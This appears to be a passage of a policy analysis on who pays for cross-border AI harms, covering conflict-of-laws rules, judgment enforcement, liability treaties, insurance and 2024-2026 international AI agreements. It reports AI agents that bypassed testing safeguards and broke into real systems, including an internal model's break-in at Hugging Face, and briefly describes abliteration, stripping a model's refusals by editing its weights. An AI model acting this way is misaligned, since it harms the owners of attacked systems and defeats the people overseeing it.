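A court doesn't always apply its own country's law. In the EU, the Rome II regulation sets out which country's law courts must apply to claims that don't arise from a contract, and Britain kept its rules after leaving. Under Article 4, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. If the victim and the defendant live in the same country, courts apply that country's law instead. A court can also depart from the rule if the case has a manifestly closer connection with another country. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) found that the general rule had caused few problems.

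Claims over defective products have their own rule in Article 5, which is part of the regulation's chapter on *Torts/Delicts*. The court considers three countries in order and stops at the first one in which the product was on the market:

1. the country where the victim lived
2. the country where somebody acquired the product
3. the country where the damage occurred

If the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen that the product would be on sale there, the law of the company's own country applies.

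Under either article, Spanish law would probably govern the guest's claim, provided the developer sells access to its model in Spain. A developer that had blocked Spanish customers could argue that it hadn't foreseen this use and that Californian law should apply. A developer that had published its weights for anyone to download would struggle to make that argument. If the guest sued in California, the court would use California's own rules to choose between the two laws, and might choose either.

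Rome II works less well when one fault injures people in many countries. If a faulty update harmed people in 20 countries, a single court might have to apply 20 laws. The European Commission reports that judges already face a "mosaic" of laws in online copyright disputes, with extra costs for translation and expert advice, and that mass accidents could raise similar problems. For defective products, the revised Product Liability Directive should reduce the problem within the EU by making national laws much alike.

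Rome II also leaves out defamation and privacy, because governments couldn't agree on a rule. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of bribery, each country therefore uses its own rules to decide which country's law applies. Cappiello (2026), in *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm*, finds that the EU's recent AI laws leave applicable law and jurisdiction largely unaddressed.

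### Whether the victim can collect

Suppose a Spanish court orders both companies to pay, and neither has assets in Spain. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to enforce one another's civil judgments without reconsidering the merits. It has applied between Britain and the EU since July 2025, so the guest might expect to collect from the property company fairly easily.

An English court could still refuse to enforce her Spanish judgment. Britain's *Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* reproduce the convention's text, which covers a judgment only if it meets one of several listed conditions. The condition for physical injuries is that the act or omission that directly caused the harm occurred in the country whose court gave the judgment, wherever the harm itself occurred. The guest breathed the gas in Seville, but the assistant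 may have been running on a server in Ireland when it closed the alarm, and the managers who relied on it were in London. The court could therefore decide that the judgment fails this condition. The judgment would still qualify if the claim arose from the activities of a Spanish branch of the company, or if the company had argued the merits in Spain without contesting the court's jurisdiction in time. Otherwise she might do better to sue in England from the start.

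The convention is narrower still for other harms from AI. Its condition for non-contractual claims covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, so it wouldn't help a business whose data an AI agent had stolen. The convention also excludes defamation and privacy, and courts may refuse to enforce punitive damages.

The developer's assets are in a country that the *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* doesn't bind. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that the United States signed the convention in 2022 but has not ratified it. China helped draft it, according to the China Justice Observer, but does not appear among the signatories. The United States may take a long time to ratify. Louise Ellen Teitz, in a comment on EAPIL's *The US Signs the Hague Judgments Conventions* (2022), pointed out that the country had signed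 a related convention in 2009 and never ratified it, largely because of disagreement about whether federal or state law should implement it.

California law allows courts to enforce many foreign money judgments if the foreign court had jurisdiction and the proceedings were fair. But a company can contest both points for years. Texaco persuaded American courts to send a pollution case to Ecuador, where the victims won a $9.5 billion judgment against Chevron, which had bought Texaco. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that the victims' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud, and barred them from enforcing it in the United States.

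European law partly solves the guest's problem. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a victim can claim against an importer or authorised representative in the EU if the manufacturer is outside it. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. She would then have somebody nearby to sue, though a representative with a small office in Dublin or Brussels may not have $3 million.

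### When the developer's home state is responsible

The guest's claim is against two companies. If neither pays, Spain might ask the United States to pay, but a state isn't normally responsible under international law for what a private company does. The state becomes responsible if it directed or controlled the company's conduct, or if it breached a duty of its own.

A state's most relevant duty is to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. This duty derives largely from a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1938 and 1941, an arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000 and to control the fumes, holding that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. Courts have since treated this as a duty of due diligence, which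 means a state must take reasonable precautions against risks it knows or should know about, but doesn't have to guarantee that no accident will happen.

It is uncertain how far this duty applies to AI. The UN's International Law Commission set out the duty in 2001 for activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". Harm from a failed gas alarm probably qualifies, while harm from a stolen database probably doesn't. An older principle, stated by the International Court of Justice in 1949, forbids a state to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about whether that principle binds them in cases of hacking, and the version that UN experts agreed on in 2015 is voluntary.

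Since the incidents of 2026, the US government has known that AI agents on American servers can break into foreign systems, so it could hardly argue that the next break-in was unforeseeable. But Spain, rather than the injured person, would have to bring the claim, and neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction. Diplomats can therefore make more use of the duty than an injured person can.

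### Treaties that settle who pays

For a few dangerous activities, states have agreed in advance who pays for damage abroad.

| | Adopted | Who pays | Limit | Insurance | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Paris and Vienna conventions | 1960 and 1963 | Plant operator, with public money behind it | €1.5 billion under the full Paris system; Vienna states set their own above a minimum | Compulsory | No major accident has tested them |
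| Space Liability Convention | 1972 | Launching state | None | Not required | One well-known claim, settled for C$3 million |
| Oil pollution conventions | 1969 and 1971, revised in 1992 | Shipowner, then a fund financed by oil importers | About $1 billion for states in all three layers | Compulsory for larger cargoes | More than 150 incidents |
| Basel liability protocol | 1999 | Waste exporter, then disposer | Set by each state above a minimum | Compulsory | Never in force |

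The nuclear conventions channel every claim to the operator of the plant, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Victims don't have to prove fault. They generally sue in the country where the accident happened, and the other member states must enforce the judgment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how the Paris system now pays in layers: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member states together. Property claims generally expire after 10 years, and injury claims after 30 under the newer rules, because radiation can cause illness decades later.

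Hardly anyone has received compensation under the conventions, however. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing. Japan was also outside them when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. The Paris and Vienna systems didn't cover each other's victims until states linked them with a protocol adopted in 1988.

Under the Space Liability Convention, the state that launches an object must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, without limit and without proof of fault. States make claims through diplomatic channels. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. This was a modest result, given that there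 was no serious doubt about whose satellite it was.

The oil conventions have the best record. States negotiated the first one after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. A tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and must have insurance if the ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. An international fund pays for damage above the owner's limit. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into the fund according to how many tonnes they receive.

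The limits can fall far short of the damage. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the owner's insurer and the fund together had about €172 million available, or about 11% of the roughly €1.6 billion in damage that Spanish courts later found. In 2003, states created a supplementary fund that raised the limit for those that joined it.

The Basel protocol was meant to cover accidents with exported hazardous waste. It would have made the exporter strictly liable until the disposal company took charge of the waste, and the disposal company strictly liable after that. This handover resembles a developer passing a model to a deployer. The protocol needed 20 ratifications and has received only about a dozen, nearly all from developing countries. The rich countries whose companies export much of the waste, and would have had to insure it, mostly stayed out.

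### Who would count as the operator of an AI model

A developer that runs a model on machines it controls and sells access to the model is in much the same position as a nuclear operator. It can shut the model down, the public knows who it is, and there are few such companies. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes strict and exclusive liability for frontier developers, up to a limit and with compulsory insurance. This liability would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses.

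Exclusive liability also protects other companies that were careless. Tran recounts that Germany and Austria objected to this when states drafted the Paris Convention. In the guest's accident, exclusive liability would protect the property company even if it had been careless. That would be a poor rule for ordinary accidents, although it may be acceptable after a catastrophe as a way to pay many victims quickly.

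A model with public weights has no obvious operator. The developer can't shut down the copies, and the person running one may be anonymous or have no money. Data centre owners have money, and could ask for proof of insurance before running a large model, much as ports check a tanker's certificate. But a model with 500 billion parameters fits in the memory of thirteen 80-gigabyte chips, so people could run it without using a large data centre. The publisher is the only party that states can reliably find and require to buy insurance, although this requirement would discourage publication.

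The space convention deals with this difficulty better than the nuclear ones, because a launching state remains liable for its satellite after losing control of it. An equivalent rule for AI would make the state from which a developer released a model liable for harm caused by any copy. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept the space rule in 1972, when governments launched nearly all satellites and debris rarely hit anything. Under the AI rule, the United States and China would be liable for millions of possible accidents involving private companies' products. Tracing an attack to a particular model would also be much harder than identifying a satellite.

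### Insuring damage of unknown size

If a policy limits what the insurer pays, the insurer doesn't need to know how large the damage could be, but it still needs to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. For a policy that pays $1 billion after a catastrophe, a fair annual premium is $1 million if the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year and $10 million if it is 1 in 100. Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from in the 1950s, so they set low limits and divided the cover among many companies.

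The oil fund depends less on prediction because it can collect money from importers after a spill. Friedman's plan to make rival developers cover the cost of a catastrophe has the same advantage. But the developers would have to remain solvent until they had to pay, and a severe AI accident might reduce the whole industry's income just when victims needed the money.

Victims or governments would still bear any damage above the limit. The Paris system's full €1.5 billion would cover 0.15% of a €1 trillion disaster. A treaty with a similar limit would be useful after an accident that injured several thousand people, but nearly irrelevant to the catastrophes that most worry supporters of red lines.

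### What Tran thinks could transfer to AI

Tran sorts cross-border risks by complexity and response time. Nuclear accidents are fairly simple but have long effects, financial crashes are complex and fast, and environmental decline is complex and slow. AI could cause harm of every kind, from a false accusation by a chatbot to an attack on a power grid or the gradual spread of bias, so copying any one treaty would leave most of these harms uncovered.

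Tran identifies four features that might still transfer to AI, though each faces an obstacle: strict liability, compensation funds, channelling liability to one party, and sharing the risk between states. Strict liability might discourage innovation. A fund needs enough money, and if taxpayers provide it, they will be subsidising private profits. Channelling could ruin small companies, especially in poorer countries, if it made them responsible for a model they had only adapted. And states with little AI industry would ask why they should share the cost of other countries' accidents.

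Tran also discusses a scheme for the Covid-19 vaccines supplied through Covax, which paid injured people without requiring them to prove fault, including in countries with weak courts. For someone in the guest's position in such a country, a similar scheme would be far more useful than a right to sue in California. But governments had a reason to fund the vaccine scheme because they wanted everyone vaccinated, and Tran doubts they have as good a reason to fund one for commercial AI.

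The largest obstacle is rivalry between the United States and China. Each may prefer to let its companies move quickly and let foreigners bear some of the damage. Tran therefore proposes no particular institution. That caution is reasonable for a global treaty, but Tran goes too far in suggesting that it is nearly infeasible to find the right party to hold responsible. For closed frontier models, the developer is a fairly obvious choice, and the small companies that Tran worries about would pay nothing. The problem is much harder for models with public weights and for slow harms such as bias, where even the victims may be hard to identify.

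### Common liability rules, enforcement or insurance

People injured in ordinary accidents probably don't need every country to adopt the same liability rules. Rome II can already determine which law applies to the guest's claim, and Spanish law is fairly favourable to her. Common rules could leave some victims worse off. The Tumbler Ridge families sued in California because damages are higher there, and an international compromise would probably set lower damages.

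Mutual enforcement would help the claimant more. States could add an AI protocol to the Hague Convention, agreeing to enforce judgments from the country where the injury happened and to cover damage to data. The protocol would require much less agreement than a common law of liability, but the United States would have to join, and it hasn't ratified the existing convention.

Compulsory insurance wouldn't need US agreement. European countries have used it for foreign drivers for decades under the Green Card system. A bureau in the country where the accident happened pays the victim under local law and recovers the money from the driver's insurer, and each country keeps its own rules on fault. The EU could similarly require companies that sell frontier models or high-risk AI products there to carry cover from an insurer with assets in Europe, and let victims claim from it directly. The guest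 would then not need to enforce a judgment in California. This would be the most practical first step for injuries like hers, though it would miss developers that don't sell in Europe, and insurers might charge a lot until they had experience of claims.

Compensation for an AI catastrophe would require a treaty, because no single country's insurance market could cover the losses. The treaty's members would have to agree on what counts as an AI catastrophe, who pays first, where to cap liability and who contributes to a fund. The countries with the leading developers would contribute most, and the oil spill conventions suggest they might be reluctant. China has joined the main oil spill fund only for Hong Kong. The United States stayed out and set up its own fund under domestic law.

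## What governments have agreed and refused so far

No government has yet signed an AI treaty that would settle who pays the injured guest in Seville. Most of the agreements governments have signed are political and deal far more with testing models than with banning them or paying for the damage they do. The table covers the six main efforts since 2024. A state's absence from a list isn't always a refusal, because some lists stayed open and some groups never included every state.

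| | Who took part | Who stayed out | Does it bind? | Unacceptable risks | Monitoring | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | Ten signatories on the first day, including the US, Britain and the EU; later Canada, Japan and Switzerland | China, India, Russia | Yes, for those that ratify, once five have | Each state decides which uses to ban | National oversight, with reports to other members | Remedies for human rights violations |
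| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created August 2025 | Open to all UN members | The US voted against the panel's membership | No | Panel assesses risks but can't prescribe rules | Topic for discussion | Accountability is a topic for discussion |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India (on 22 September) | No | AI must stay under human control; no list of bans | Testing before release, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | Nothing |
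| Security Council meeting, 23 September 2026 | Council members and invited speakers | – | No | Loss of control and misuse discussed | Proposals only | Nothing agreed |
| US-China incident channel, 25 September 2026 | US and China | All other states | No formal agreement | No agreed list | Warnings of serious incidents | Nothing announced |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Nine states and at least nine companies | US, China, Google, Meta, xAI | No | Names misuse and loss of control; no bans | Common evaluations, disclosure, incident reports | Policymakers "recognize" a need for clear rules |

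### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention takes effect a few months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The Biden administration signed for the United States. The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI, so it has little reason to seek ratification.

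The convention requires each party to consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it judges incompatible with human rights, but it doesn't list any forbidden uses. One party could ban live facial recognition while another allowed its police to use it, and both could claim to comply. Each party runs its own oversight and reports to a conference of all the parties, which has no inspectors. Parties must offer effective remedies to people whose human rights an AI system has violated. That requirement would probably be too general to get compensation for the guest, whose injury looks like an ordinary accident.

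The convention has wide exemptions. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's duties or take other suitable measures. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on unreleased systems, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. OpenAI was a private company testing an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue on several grounds that the convention didn't apply.

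This is still the only one of the six efforts designed to create legal duties. Governments were willing to accept it partly because it leaves most decisions to them.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel summarises existing research and must stay "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it could explain what went wrong at OpenAI but couldn't recommend a ban. It also can't demand a developer's records. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners, and first met in Geneva in July 2026.

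The Dialogue ends with its two co-chairs' summary of what delegations said rather than a negotiated text, so no single delegation can block it. But the summary doesn't commit any delegation, and a government that dislikes a passage can reply that the co-chairs wrote it.

The Assembly had set up both bodies without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States called a vote on the panel's 40 members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. American diplomats argued that governing AI was not a matter for the UN. The vote shows that the panel has broad support, but a majority in the Assembly can't make an American company cooperate with it.

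The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The secretary-general named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. Mentioning AI does not necessarily mean supporting global rules, and many of the speakers were asking for better access to the technology.

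### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to other leaders two days before the Security Council met. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
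2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request should be addressed to governments, because a company can't make its own tests mandatory. The EU already requires testing for models with systemic risk. Other signatories could make testing a condition of selling in their markets without waiting for the US government.

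The request also doesn't match the events that prompted it. The leaders cite AI systems that bypassed testing safeguards and broke into real systems. A test before release would not have caught the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and shared incident reports would have been more useful.

The third request is the most ambitious. A model that crossed a threshold would trigger a meeting of states instead of an automatic ban. Governments could accept this more easily because they wouldn't have to decide in advance what to forbid. But diplomats take weeks to convene, and a developer could have released the model by then. The leaders also propose no threshold, and "explore" commits them to very little. The appeal doesn't cover who pays for harm.

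Reports differ on how many countries signed. The original list has 22 names, from 20 countries according to the Finnish announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two of the names are from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries besides the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or Finland may have been counted twice. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), which seems to refer to the same appeal, put the number at about 30 by 2 November.

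The first signatories included Germany, Spain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The countries with the most AI power were largely missing. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, and only five of the 19 countries in the G20 were on the original list. An institution without the United States and China could still set standards and train evaluators, but it could not verify what happens in the data centres that matter most.

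### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026, and its foreign minister chaired a Council meeting on the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

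That argument matters because the Council, unlike the General Assembly, can bind every UN member. It used this power on a similar problem in 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A resolution modelled on it would not need ratification by states, and could oblige every state to make its developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons, the danger that Dario Amodei urged the same meeting to address first.

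But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, and the meeting was a briefing, with no resolution under consideration. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, insisted that such discussions must not "drift toward global governance". He objected to where the talks might lead, and his government agreed to talks with China two days later.

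### The US-China incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but it ended without a formal AI agreement.

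The White House then reported that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that they also established a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next high-level exchange due by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. These details came from the American side, and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Beijing did not comment immediately. The article also contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control.

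US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert.

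The channel's usefulness depends on those details. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in 1963, they specified the cable routes and the number of teleprinters, and it was working within about ten weeks. China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but the Chinese ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

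If an American developer's agents broke into a Shanghai hospital's network, the US government could warn China only if it knew about the break-in, and reporting to federal authorities is voluntary. OpenAI took eight days to notice July's attack, and during that time even a well-staffed channel between the two governments could not have been used to send a warning. The channel's value therefore depends on domestic reporting rules that neither country has offered to discuss.

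Beijing would also have to believe the warning. A government that had attacked the hospital deliberately could send the same message and blame an AI agent. The developer's logs could help establish whether the attack was deliberate, but they might reveal how the model works. Regular contact between officials on both sides would also help, which is a good reason to hold the talks even if they settle little at first.

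Trump's refusal in October to work with China on AI safety is hard to reconcile with a dialogue that Bessent said Trump himself had ordered. Perhaps Trump is willing to exchange warnings but not to accept limits, which would burden American companies much more.

### What the signatories promised in Paris

The Paris Declaration of 9 November is the longest of the recent texts and the only one that companies signed alongside governments. It also contains the most on monitoring and liability, though the strength of many of those provisions depends on the verbs they use.

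The two published copies of the declaration list slightly different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The declaration was still open to endorsements, which probably explains the difference. Both copies list Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a group that includes both the victim of July's break-in and the company responsible for it. Only the Canadian copy lists Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

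In the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the French president's office, participants agreed that results were urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian copy, which may be an earlier draft, also leaves out verification at that point. No later passage explains how verification would work.

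Developers made two fairly firm promises. The first was to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, though they didn't say when or to whom. The second was to have a way of shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use, the stage at which the Hugging Face incident happened and which many national rules barely reach. The second promise doesn't cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A shutdown also depends on somebody noticing a reason for it, and developers made no promise about how quickly that should happen.

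The developers' other commitments are weaker. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that dislikes outside testers could use any of those qualifications to refuse them. Developers only "acknowledge" the danger that people will strip safeguards from open models, for instance by abliteration, which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also "recognize" the importance of monitoring new abilities in real time and of protecting internal researchers, but commit only to "working on" a clear governance structure.

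The signatories jointly committed to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". It is unclear which authority that would be for Anthropic and OpenAI, because their own government didn't sign and relies on voluntary agreements. If the phrase means the authorities of each country where they sell, the promise mostly repeats their duty to obey the law there.

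The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing information quickly, including about warning signs that come before serious harm. But no one has to report anything by any date. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Policymakers made one clear promise of their own, to offer confidential channels where whistleblowers can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

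The text has only one sentence on liability. In it, policymakers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify responsibility and accountability for "large-scale damages", including harm that crosses borders, both to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. None of the other recent texts goes this far, and it is useful to have governments and leading developers on record that cross-border damage is a problem.

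However, the sentence leaves open whether developers should pay without proof of fault, which country's courts should hear a claim, and how much damage counts as large-scale. A strict liability law with compulsory insurance would clarify who is responsible, but so would a law that capped developers' liability at a low figure or one that made deployers pay for everything. The companies could sign because any of these laws would also give them legal certainty. The sentence would not help the guest in Seville, since one injury is presumably not large-scale.

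In the declaration, the Paris signatories name hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as the risks that deserve most attention, but they set no red lines or thresholds. In one respect this is a step back from the Seoul summit of 2024, where companies promised to set levels of risk they would treat as intolerable. The Paris signatories cite those commitments as groundwork but do not repeat them.

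*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helps run the red-lines campaign, complained that the text cannot be enforced. The text does lack legal force between states, but it may matter more for companies than it seems. Several American states are already suing OpenAI under consumer protection law for allegedly misleading the public about safety, and prosecutors can quote a promise made in front of nine governments. If a developer turned out to have no way of shutting down a model in training, the Paris text could be used as evidence against it.

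The promises also cover only part of the industry. Of the six companies that signed the White House's Joint Commitment in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on the Paris lists. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are absent, as are all Chinese developers.

### Why the main powers disagree

The United States objects to global governance as such. At India's AI summit in February 2026, Kratsios argued that AI can't lead to a better future under bureaucracy and central control. Serious arguments support that position. American companies build many of the most capable models, so they would bear much of the burden of rules written mainly by countries that have no such companies. Methods for verifying China's compliance are also not ready. But other countries bear some of the risk from American models, and Washington has offered them little in place of common rules.

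China wants the UN at the centre of global AI governance. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The Center on International Cooperation describes China and the United States as taking opposite positions in the Security Council in response to France. China's policy serves its interests, as America's does. Many developing countries share its view that the UN should lead, and a UN system would make it harder for the United States to decide alone who gets advanced technology. Supporting the UN also requires little of China while no UN body has the power to inspect a Chinese data centre. Its support would be more convincing if it proposed such inspections itself.

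Russia prefers national control of AI. In 2023 it told the Security Council that it opposed supranational bodies to oversee AI and the application of one country's rules beyond that country's borders. Russia and the United States dislike some of the same proposals, but for different reasons. Russia has few frontier developers to protect, but it wants to remain free to regulate and use AI as it likes. It can veto any binding Council resolution.

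European governments are the main supporters of binding rules. The EU has its AI Act and signed the Council of Europe's convention. They are less united about what to do next. Germany and the Commission signed the Call but do not appear on the Paris lists, while France was not among the Call's signatories in September but later hosted the Paris meeting. Britain has no general AI law. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from an earlier AI summit in Paris, partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. It did sign in November, which suggests that it finds a text about testing and incidents easier to accept.

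For many developing countries, the first concern is access. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN. These countries have reason to fear that rules written without them will protect the countries that wrote them. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, for example, would take away the models that a university in Nairobi can most easily adapt. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, whose signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits. The Paris signatories hope to make evaluation methods accessible in more regions. Neither text provides funding, so these governments would be right to ask who will pay for the laboratories and staff.

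### The next meetings

The G20, a group of large economies, produced technology principles in September 2026, while the United States held its presidency. G20 texts create no legal duties, but the group includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, and no coalition of the willing includes all five. Its leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi agreed in September to meet twice more in 2026, at summits in China and the United States, and they could use the Miami summit to announce how the incident channel will work. South Africa may have no say there, because Trump announced in November 2025 that he would not invite it.

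Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc reported that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. The G20 normally works by consensus, so he would need the United States and China to agree on a text, although in 2025 the other members adopted a leaders' declaration over American objections. An agreement on limits for frontier models seems out of reach on that timetable. A common form for reporting incidents looks more realistic, because the Call, the Paris Declaration and the US-China channel all deal with incidents in some way.

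Britain has started with friendly countries, signing the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 12 November. The two countries plan to share methods for testing advanced models and look for ways their initiatives can reinforce each other internationally. They state that the document creates no rights or obligations. Norway is a useful partner for Britain's plan because it helped to launch the Call, and some of the Call's signatories will be at the G20.

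The UN Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs are then supposed to consult governments on common understandings about priorities for governing AI, before a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding technology agreement that UN members adopted in 2024. The consultations will be harder than writing a summary, because the American delegation will have to decide whether to object.

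## Whether agreement on the three questions must come first

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants governments to move faster than those consultations. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged them to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If states must settle all three questions before making any rules, they have no realistic chance of meeting that timetable.

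### The argument for settling them first

The case for agreement first has three premises:

1. A rule has to name what it forbids, so states must first agree on which risks are unacceptable.
2. A state won't hold back its own AI industry unless it can tell whether its rivals are cheating, so states must first agree on monitoring and verification.
3. Developers won't obey a rule unless breaking it costs them something, so states must first agree on liability.

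It would follow that global rules have to wait for all three agreements.

Few writers defend the whole argument, but many hold views close to part of it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. According to the preamble of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the treaty's stability depends on being able to verify every party's compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes settling much at once, in a treaty with a computing threshold, compulsory audits, and a network of AI safety institutes that could pause development.

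The red-lines campaign also proposes a sequence. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, governments would define the lines, scientists would then establish verifiable standards, global forums would endorse them, and a binding treaty would come last.

The claim that states must agree on all three questions first is weakest on timing, because a rule may eventually need something that it doesn't need when governments sign it. To sign an agreement, governments only have to prefer it to having none. To work, the agreement has to change what developers do, and to last, it has to survive new technology, new governments and accusations of cheating.

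### Naming what is forbidden

States have signed important bans without defining them precisely. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but it does not list specific agents or set quantity limits. Governments could therefore sign it without first settling which laboratory work was allowed, but a government that wanted to cheat could later describe its weapons work as vaccine research.

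*What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, responds directly to the first premise. It argues that countries with clear and largely shared goals reach strong treaties, so the exact rules matter less at the start than whether the countries share a risk that requires action. It adds that a government may accept a clause it dislikes in return for concessions elsewhere, and that nobody yet knows what the United States or China would refuse outright.

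That seems right about opening negotiations but less convincing about finishing them, because a developer can't determine from a shared goal whether it may start a particular training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers a compromise. Its draft treaty sets computing thresholds while acknowledging that they are imperfect and will have to fall as algorithms improve. It also commits the parties to negotiate an international monitoring body later. Governments could begin with provisional thresholds if they also agreed on how to change them.

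### How much detection a state needs

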